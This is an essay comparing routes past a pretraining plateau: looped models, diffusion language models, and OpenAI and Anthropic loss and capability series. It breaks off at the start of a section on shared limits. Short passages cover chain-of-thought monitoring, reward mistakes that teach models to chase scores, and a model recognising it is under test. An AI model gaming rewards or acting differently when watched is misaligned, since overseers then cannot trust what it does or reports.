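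Some researchers doubt that developers should protect written reasoning. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI calls it too fragile a basis for long-term safety. A colleague who posts as "roon" predicts that within a year, using tools to read a model's internal vectors will work at least as well as reading its words. Greenblatt doubts this prediction, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the chain of thought the best current tool for safety. If roon's prediction came true, developers would lose their main reason to keep loops shallow.

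At present, companies probably lose little by holding back on recurrence, because extra loops bring small gains and are hard to train. The choice would become difficult if someone found a design that made hundreds of loops worthwhile, or if pretraining stalled and recurrence was one of the few ways left to improve a model. Kokotajlo's reply to Lunt relied on companies then putting much more money into recurrent models. They might well do so, but a company that took its promises seriously could decline to use a working recurrent design at full depth until it had another way to check what the model was doing.

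## Generating text by diffusion

Diffusion language models refine many positions at once, unlike autoregressive models, which write one token at a time from left to right. The idea comes from image generation, where a model gradually turns random noise into a picture. Supporters think diffusion could keep language models improving after ordinary pretraining stalls, because diffusion models may learn more from a fixed amount of text, write faster and revise what they have already written.

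### Learning to fill in blanks

Most diffusion language models rely on masking, which means hiding tokens and training the model to restore them. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out the procedure for LLaDA, an early large model of this type. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a training text and draw a random number *t* between 0 and 1.
2. Hide each token with probability *t*.
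3. The model reads the remaining tokens, on both sides of each blank, and gives probabilities for the hidden ones.
4. Calculate the loss on the hidden tokens only, divide it by *t* and adjust the parameters.

For "I really like chocolate" and *t* = 0.5, the result might be "I ___ like ___". If the model gives "really" a probability of 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1, the minus logs are 0.69 and 2.30, which add up to 3.00. Dividing by *t* gives 5.99, or 1.50 for each of the four tokens. In symbols, the training objective for a whole text is

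L = −E[(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | xₜ)]

Here xₜ is the text with its blanks, xᵢ is the original token at position *i*, and the sum covers only the hidden positions. E is the average over texts, values of *t* and random choices of which tokens to hide. Dividing by *t* corrects for the number of blanks. Without it, a text with a tenth of its tokens hidden would count for much less than one with nine-tenths hidden.

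To write, the model starts with the user's prompt followed by blanks. In each round it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of its predictions, usually the ones it is most confident about, and erases the rest. With 100 blanks and ten rounds, it would keep about ten new tokens per round.

### Why parallel words can clash

Suppose the next two words are the name of a city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. A perfect model gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. But masked diffusion chooses each token within a round independently, as the formulas in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) show. If it fills both blanks in the same round, it is as likely to write "New Angeles" or "Los York" as either real name.

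| | York | Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | 25% | 25% |
| **Los** | 25% | 25% |

Half the time the model writes "New Angeles" or "Los York". More training can't fix this, because the probabilities for each blank are already correct. The error comes from choosing the two words independently. If the model fills only one blank per round, "New" is already in place when it chooses the second word, so it picks "York". But a text of 100 tokens then takes 100 rounds, and the advantage of working in parallel is gone.

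Keeping only confident predictions reduces these errors. If the model assigns 99% probability to each of two words, choosing them independently produces both 98% of the time. A diffusion model can therefore fill predictable stretches quickly, but has to slow down where its predictions are uncertain and the words depend on each other.

In tests by Nie and colleagues, a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters matched an autoregressive model of the same size on a chat benchmark while writing 1.4 times faster. With more rounds, it wrote better answers but took 1.4 times as long as the autoregressive model. However, the diffusion model had received 16 times as much pretraining. Because speed and quality both depend on the number of rounds, the survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that comparisons based on a single number are easy to misread.

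### The compute penalty

The factor of 16 comes from a scaling study in the same paper, in which Nie and colleagues trained both kinds of model using 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Loss fell at about the same rate for both, but diffusion needed roughly 16 times as much compute to reach a given loss. If compute grew tenfold every 20 months, as it has in the past, that would put a developer using diffusion about two years behind.

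*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests two causes. An autoregressive model learns from every token in a text, while a diffusion model learns only from the hidden ones, which are half the tokens on average. The autoregressive model also learns only one task, predicting the next token, while the diffusion model has to learn to fill in blanks in any order.

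The penalty has shrunk since then. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) reported results from about 1,700 small models. The table shows how much compute each version needed to match an autoregressive model's loss.

| Version | Compute needed, relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Masked diffusion with the 2024 scoring method | 17.8 times |
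| The same models with exact scoring | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 16, separate encoder and decoder | 6.3 times |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder and decoder | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0 times |

The first improvement came from scoring the same models differently. The objective L is only an upper bound on a model's true loss. It equals the average loss when the model fills in blanks one at a time in random order, which no one does in practice. Wang and colleagues instead scored each model in the order it would actually use, starting with the token it was most confident about.

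Block diffusion, the next improvement, has the model write short blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. Training a block model normally requires running both a clean and a masked copy of the text through the whole network. An encoder-decoder version saves compute by using some layers to process the finished text and the others to fill in the blanks.

Part of the progress comes from making diffusion more like autoregression. A model with blocks of one token would be an ordinary autoregressive model, and one with blocks of four can write at most four tokens per round. But blocks of 4 to 32 tokens are standard in today's large diffusion models, so a three- to eightfold penalty is a fair estimate for current designs. The gap held at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the largest budget tested, but Chinchilla used about 2,000 times as much compute.

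Scale alone is unlikely to close the gap. With exact scoring, the loss of full-sequence diffusion falls slightly faster than that of autoregressive models, but the two fitted curves would not meet until roughly 10³⁷ FLOP. This is far beyond both the "latency wall" that Epoch AI estimates at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP and the range in which Wang and colleagues trust their fits.

### Other kinds of noise

Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about scale. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, they compared masking with uniform diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks. The model has to work out which tokens are wrong as well as what belongs there. This is harder to learn, but the disadvantage shrank as the models grew, with uniform diffusion's loss going from 3.2% higher than masking's at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.7% higher at 10²¹.

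Their largest model, with 10 billion parameters and 10²² FLOP of training, followed the same trend as DeepSeek's autoregressive models. But the models were trained on different text and tokens, and von Rütte and colleagues acknowledge that their loss can't be compared directly with an autoregressive model's. Studies that trained both kinds of model on the same text still found a large penalty. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a penalty of about 14 times for masked diffusion with an improved training loss and, according to Wang and colleagues, 23 times for uniform diffusion.

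Uniform diffusion may still be useful when text is scarce. In the fits by von Rütte and colleagues, the optimal amount of training text grows only 6.6 times when compute grows 100 times, compared with about 10.5 times in the Chinchilla study. The difference could be partly due to the choice of training text.

A third approach, continuous diffusion, adds noise to the numbers that represent each token. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) estimated that it needs 64 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to perform equally well, and most researchers turned to masking. Dieleman describes a recent revival of the continuous approach in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026). The latest estimate cited by Wang and colleagues is lower, at 20 times.

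### Learning more from repeated text

These penalties apply when fresh text is plentiful. Diffusion does better when text runs short and developers have to repeat it. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and further training made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and was still improving.

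Repeated text was almost as useful as new text for about 100 epochs in diffusion models, compared with about four in autoregressive models. The fits behind these figures use Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, but replace its constant of 15 with about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive ones. With these constants, 100 passes over a trillion tokens are equivalent to 91 trillion new tokens for a diffusion model and 31 trillion for an autoregressive one. Diffusion models also learn less from each new token, so this difference does not make them three times better.

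*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with larger models. A diffusion model with a billion parameters did about as well on 500 million unique tokens as an autoregressive one on 1.5 billion. After 480 epochs on a billion tokens, a diffusion model scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, and 33% on MMLU. The autoregressive scores were 41% and 29%, and guessing gets 25% on both tests. Diffusion models also eventually overfit, but much later than autoregressive ones.

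These gains take a great deal of compute. Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as an autoregressive one to reach its full potential. In the fit by Prabhudesai and colleagues, every tenfold increase in unique text raises the compute at which diffusion overtakes by a factor of about 150:

| Unique tokens | Compute at which diffusion overtakes (FLOP) |
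|---|---|
| 100 million | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion | 10²⁴ |
| 15 trillion | 10³¹ |

The last row uses the size of the largest training sets in the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues. It extrapolates the fit to 150,000 times more text than the largest dataset used in the fit, so the figure could be badly wrong. It may well be too high, since Ni and colleagues saw diffusion overtake with much less compute. They trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, which takes around 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, a seventieth of the figure in the table, and diffusion pulled ahead on programming tests. However, they compared test scores between models of equal size, whereas the formula compares the lowest loss each method can reach.

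Diffusion therefore looks most useful where little text is available, such as for a rare programming language or medical records. For a general model with trillions of tokens available, diffusion may need more compute than developers can get.

### Diffusion or just noise

Diffusion may also not be the cause of the gains. Hiding random tokens means the model never sees quite the same text twice, which makes memorising harder. Autoregressive models can get similar protection from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, or from the stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues used on fixed text.

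In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, standard settings | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with random input tokens hidden | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
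| Autoregressive, with stronger weight decay | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Hiding input tokens gave an autoregressive model nearly all the benefit of diffusion, even though it still predicted text from left to right. Dropout and weight decay did better than either token hiding or diffusion.

Prabhudesai and colleagues, who support diffusion, had already tried dropout and hidden tokens on autoregressive models and found that neither helped. Training an autoregressive model on 16 different word orders did bring it close to diffusion, and they concluded that the benefit comes from practice with many orders. However, they applied dropout only to attention. Gao and colleagues found that dropout there barely improved benchmark scores, while applying it to the computation that follows attention produced a large gain.

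The conflict with Ni and colleagues is harder to explain, because dropout helped their autoregressive model but did not close the gap with diffusion. They used a larger model and a third as much text as Gao and colleagues, both of which favour diffusion according to their own results. Gao and colleagues may also have stopped training too early, since diffusion models can keep improving for hundreds of epochs. They also did not give the diffusion model the extra regularisation that helped the autoregressive model.

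Later work mostly supports the critics, as do the weight decay results from Xu and colleagues. The ensembles that Kim and colleagues trained also brought a gain similar to diffusion's threefold gain, though it was measured differently and on far less text. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) predicts that diffusion will beat simpler ways of hiding information when text is scarce, but notes that nobody has shown it to be the best.

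If developers run out of training text, they can therefore probably get much of the benefit of diffusion without giving up autoregressive models. The experiments still show that a model can learn more from a fixed amount of text than it does in standard training, which makes a text shortage less serious whichever method proves better.

### Faster writing and more reasoning

The clearest advantage of diffusion today is speed for a single user. An autoregressive model has to read its parameters from memory for each token it writes, and the chip does little arithmetic meanwhile. According to the figures that Wang and colleagues use, Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 300 operations for every byte it reads, but writing one token for one user requires only about one operation per byte. A diffusion model that works on 256 positions at once does about 256 times as much arithmetic on the same data,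 so the extra positions add little time.

A busy data centre can instead fill the chip by generating one token for each of 256 users at once. Diffusion then has almost no idle capacity to use, and any extra rounds add to the chip's work. Its speed advantage is therefore greatest on a personal machine or in an application where a customer needs an immediate answer.

Google's DiffusionGemma generates 1,107 tokens a second, compared with 303 for the Gemma 4 model of the same size, according to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*. But it scores lower on every quality test in Google's comparison, including those for mathematics, science and programming.

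The start-up Inception sells diffusion models under the name Mercury. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports that, by the company's figures, Mercury 2, launched in February 2026, took an average of 1.7 seconds to answer, compared with 14.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Mercury 2 scored higher on AIME (91% against 78%) but much lower on difficult science questions (74% against 90%) and programming (67% against 91%). Its output tokens cost a quarter as much as Gemini's, although prices depend on business strategy as well as computing costs.

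Faster writing makes long chains of thought more practical. A chain of a million tokens takes about 15 minutes at DiffusionGemma's speed, compared with almost an hour at Gemma 4's. If longer reasoning helps diffusion models as much as it helps other models, they could reason for longer in the time saved and make up some of the difference in quality.

However, tokens written in parallel do not add sequential steps. A model that writes 1,000 tokens in 250 rounds passes through its layers only 250 times. If a problem needs 1,000 sequential passes, a diffusion model has to run 1,000 rounds, and most of its speed advantage disappears. Hard reasoning also tends to contain tokens that depend closely on each other, such as the digits of successive results, and writing them in parallel risks the "New Angeles" error.

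### Changing earlier words

Not every diffusion model can revise its text, though descriptions of diffusion suggest otherwise. Von Rütte and colleagues point out that a plain masked model can't change a token after filling it in, because each position goes from blank to filled exactly once. Uniform diffusion can replace any token in any round, and models that combine masking with uniform noise can also make corrections. Masked models can gain some of this ability by erasing low-confidence tokens and predicting them again. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) includes this kind of refinement and error correction among the building blocks of recent models.

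DiffusionGemma can use the text on both sides of a blank, so it is well suited to inserting a missing passage or filling a gap in a program. Diffusion also reduces the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer a question that starts from B. In tests by Nie and colleagues, their 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model overcame this problem, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did not.

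An autoregressive model can already correct mistakes in its chain of thought. A diffusion model could revise its text in place and save the tokens that a new attempt takes, but this would improve reasoning only if the model could recognise its mistakes, which both kinds of model have to learn. The Decoder reports in *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* that iLLaDA, a diffusion model and successor to LLaDA, sometimes gets stuck in repetitive loops on harder problems.

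### How far behind the best models are

Diffusion language models have quickly grown in size. The original LLaDA had 8 billion parameters and performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size on 15 standard tasks, according to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025). In December 2025, researchers from Ant Group and several universities scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues).

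iLLaDA has the same size as LLaDA, but Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, compared with 2.3 trillion for LLaDA. The base model averaged 63.9 on a set of benchmarks, slightly above the 63.3 of Alibaba's autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B. After further training to follow instructions, iLLaDA scored 67.1 and Qwen2.5 scored 77.1. Mathematics and programming account for most of that difference.

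The strongest diffusion model on sale in autumn 2026 is probably Mercury 2.5, released on 8 September. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* describes it as the largest diffusion language model ever trained, to the company's knowledge, but gives no parameter count. Inception says it is comparable to GPT-5.6 Luna on a low setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. These are cheap, fast models, well below flagships such as GPT-6 Astra. Inception has an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, so its choice of these models is good evidence that diffusion has not reached the frontier.

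### Less investment or a worse method

Diffusion may be behind because developers have spent much less on it. Training iLLaDA took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as Chinchilla in 2022. Inception raised $50 million in November 2025, while developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions. Researchers have also had years to tune training settings for autoregressive models, and Ni and colleagues think that borrowing those settings puts diffusion at a disadvantage. The fall in the compute penalty since 2024 suggests that more research would improve diffusion further.

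iLLaDA's results also fit this explanation. Its base model performed about as well as Qwen2.5, and Nie and colleagues attribute the later gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 had. But Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and iLLaDA may have benefited from two more years of progress in choosing training text.

The evidence that diffusion is a worse method comes from comparing more closely matched models. Wang and colleagues used the same text and compute for both kinds of model, so unequal resources can't explain their results, though better training settings might reduce the gap. Google, one of the richest AI companies, built DiffusionGemma on the same base as Gemma 4, yet it does worse than Gemma 4 on every test. Part of that difference comes from writing 256 tokens at once, and Google released the model as an experiment in speed.

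Both explanations are probably right. Current diffusion models need three to eight times as much compute to reach the same loss, but that penalty is too small to explain the whole gap between Mercury 2.5 and the flagships. A developer with plenty of compute but little text might accept the penalty if dropout, weight decay and ensembles did not offer a solution that takes less compute. For a developer short of compute, diffusion would make pretraining harder. Inception is already training a larger model, which will show how much diffusion models can improve with more investment. But only a comparison with an autoregressive model trained on the same text with the same compute could show how much the method itself worsens performance.

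## OpenAI's pretraining loss and model capability, 2022 to 2026

If there are several routes around a scaling wall, a company whose pretraining stops improving should still be able to build better models. OpenAI's history comes close to testing this, because by the company's own measure its pretraining barely improved between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

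### The disappointing runs of 2024

Reports of trouble with pretraining spread in autumn 2024. Bloomberg, as quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic was behind schedule with Claude 3.5 Opus. The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion, the intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters around the same time that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

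The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed. It wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus was finished and had performed well, but that Anthropic was using it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to evaluate Sonnet's answers. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous large model, Claude 3 Opus, and $15 for Sonnet. It had little reason to sell the new large model if it could pass most of that model's ability on to a smaller one.

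OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The launch documents called it the company's largest model but "not a frontier model", a phrase OpenAI later removed, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet*. It cost much more to use than OpenAI's other models and scored lower on benchmarks than some that were months older. Ord, writing for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, notes that OpenAI increased pretraining compute by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model.

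### The loss series

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards as part of a proposal for shared limits on AI development. It measured them on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied with Anthropic's figures and discussed OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

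The table combines values from OpenAI's text with more exact ones from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
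| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

A loss of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token was about 37%. This mean is 40% for GPT-4, 42% for GPT-4.5, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the unreleased model.

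Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in the chart. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5, also from 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5 had a year earlier, and the largest improvements came after that.

The series supports The Information's report about Orion. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, while the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had been 0.08. Still, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's loss by more than any other model OpenAI released before 2026.

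In 2026, OpenAI's models went well below the loss floor that a forecaster in 2025 could easily have inferred from this small drop. In the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. If the drop of 0.034 was that third, GPT-4 had only about 0.10 of avoidable loss, which puts the floor near 0.81. The calculation assumes that developers add compute and change nothing else, so it gives little information about how far better text or a better model design could lower the loss.

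### Better models at the same loss

While the loss stayed nearly flat, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 153.8 for GPT-5.2, though little of that progress came in the first year. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted just over three months. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the index. If that version uses about the same scale as Epoch AI's, the score suggests that OpenAI had made little progress in the 14 months since GPT-4.

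Then OpenAI began training its models to reason. The first, o1, scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss, and o3 added another 6.5 points with a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5, which was not trained to reason, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o because of its larger pretraining run. Training models to reason therefore improved scores more than using ten times the pretraining compute did, and o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite its weaker base model.

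Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The larger increase came with Claude 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

Epoch AI also compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic benchmark gains in both. It used different benchmarks for each step, choosing the ones people followed at the time, so the comparison can't show that the steps were equally large. Still, the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 show that OpenAI could make another large advance with almost no improvement in its base models' loss.

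This is the best historical evidence for the argument, because at least one other route could produce large gains and was ready for use in a leading company's products. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. But o1 came out 21 months after GPT-4, which is longer than the "few months of confusion" that Alexander expects. OpenAI may have started work on reasoning long before anyone thought pretraining was in trouble, so the gap doesn't show how quickly a company could respond if pretraining suddenly stopped producing gains.

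Reasoning is only one of the alternative routes. Nothing in the record before 2026 suggests that looping or diffusion contributed to OpenAI's progress, so this period can't show whether either would have been ready if reasoning had failed too.

### Compute moved elsewhere

A flat loss would be stronger evidence of a wall if OpenAI had kept training larger models without improvement, but the chart shows few such attempts. GPT-4o and o1 probably share a base model, which would explain their identical losses and make them a single pretraining result. GPT-4.5 is the only model released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that is known to have used much more pretraining compute, and its loss was lower.

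Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI then used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from October 2025, each GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining.

One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably closer to half of the total, for about three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Training a model 100 times larger every two years would require a company to increase its computing capacity tenfold each year, which Josh You considered unrealistic. Training one every three years might be possible, with capacity growing about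 fivefold a year.

The other reason was that reasoning gave better results for the money. You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from a competitor. Researchers at Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger pretraining runs with GPT-6, once the company had more chips.

The flat stretch is therefore better evidence of rising costs than of a wall in pretraining. Some progress may also be missing from it, because developers were making smaller models that could match older, larger ones. Suppose GPT-4o reached almost the same loss as GPT-4 with a third of the training compute. Pretraining would have become three times as efficient, but a chart of loss against release date would still look flat. Raschka, who takes OpenAI's series as evidence that pretraining is not plateauing, would like to see loss plotted against training compute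 instead, but OpenAI has not published such a chart.

If OpenAI held back on pretraining by choice, the period is a weaker test of the argument. The company went back to pretraining after about a year of releasing reasoning models, so it never tested how long reasoning could sustain progress on an unchanged base model. The early gains from reinforcement learning also took the least compute.

### Doubts about the flat stretch

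Some of the flatness may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, and a longer token is usually harder to predict.

For example, suppose a file of code contains 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 900 under the new one. GPT-4's total loss on the file is 1,000 × 0.91 = 910, and GPT-4o's is 900 × 0.904 = 814. GPT-4o's total loss is about 11% lower, although the two models' average losses per token are almost the same. Measuring the loss per byte of text would avoid this problem. OpenAI may have corrected for the change in tokenizer in some other way, but it doesn't mention doing so in its post.

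This can't explain the whole flat stretch, because GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all came after the change and have almost equal losses. Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A small test set makes each measured loss less certain, though comparisons between two models have less error when both are tested on the same files.

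The choice of text may matter more. OpenAI reports the loss on its own codebase because it relies on that measure most, but it warns that the measure would be a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on. Newer models could have the opposite problem. If OpenAI put more code into its pretraining text in 2026, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose. Raschka expects some future gains to come from work on the data mix, such as deciding how much code to include.

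### The fall in 2026

The loss fell by 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Most of this decline came within a year. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Automated research played a smaller part, although AI systems made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. If Astra loops its layers, as The Information reported, that could also have lowered the loss.

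Jakub Pachocki, who wrote OpenAI's post, connects the lower losses with new abilities. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought. Models below 0.8 became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't say what they will be.

These thresholds only describe what happened. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz adds that many things improved at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics. Whether it did is hard to settle, because reasoning training greatly improved OpenAI's models at mathematics between 2024 and 2025 while the loss stayed constant, and OpenAI continued that training in 2026.

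Broader measures of capability also didn't speed up as much as pretraining. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calculated in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than before. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores in the table don't show one either. OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, when the loss was flat, or about 24 points a year. It gained 27.4 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 17 points a year.

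Reasoning training may have already produced its easiest gains by 2025, and better pretraining may then have made up for its slowing. If so, pretraining was necessary to maintain the usual rate of progress. Alternatively, the index may become less sensitive near the top of its range, or the fall in loss may exaggerate how much the base models improved. The available figures fit all three explanations.

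### Other companies' losses

OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat for a time while its models improved, and then the flat stretch ended. From OpenAI's data alone, we can't separate the effects of pretraining's limits from those of the company's own decisions. Figures from Microsoft and Anthropic help narrow down the reasons.

Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said this was close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so their losses are directly comparable. Microsoft was therefore the second developer to get well below the loss at which OpenAI's models had stayed for almost three years.

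Anthropic's loss series uses its own text and units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the shape of the curve can be compared with OpenAI's, but the loss values cannot.

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
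| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss fell by 11% between March 2023 and June 2024, while OpenAI's hardly changed. Claude 1 may have had more room for improvement than GPT-4, but Anthropic's drop makes it less likely that pretraining had stopped working for everyone. Both companies' losses were flat from mid-2024 to early 2025 and fell quickly in 2026. The companies used different test sets, so a fault in one test set is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

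Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. These include some that were the most capable available. 10²⁶ FLOP is a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed on the old trend. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size uses about 18 trillion tokens, far less than Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the usable text on the public web.

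Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, pretraining could improve more than forecasts based on ever-larger runs suggest, because better methods can lower the loss before chips or text run out. Anthropic has not published the calculations behind these figures. It also has a policy interest in them, since it wants the threshold in laws that apply above 10²⁶ FLOP lowered to 10²⁵.

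### Anthropic's case against relying on loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit on development, partly because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Developers could also easily make the loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add another training objective, or switch to a different one, such as diffusion, for which the usual loss is a poor measure. None of these changes has to make the finished model less capable, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To make a model look weaker on a capability index, developers would have to either sell a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors could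 more easily detect.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the argument that developers would turn to other routes after a wall. He thinks the shift could be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one task assigns rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want.

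As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. From the smallest base model to the largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. He treats the result as preliminary because the largest model was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He also concedes OpenAI's point that models with a lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, but he expects better base models to make better monitors too.

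## Limits that all the routes share

The case against a hard plateau is strongest if the routes fail independently. A simple calculation with invented percentages illustrates how much a shared cause of failure could weaken that case.

### The arithmetic of a shared limit

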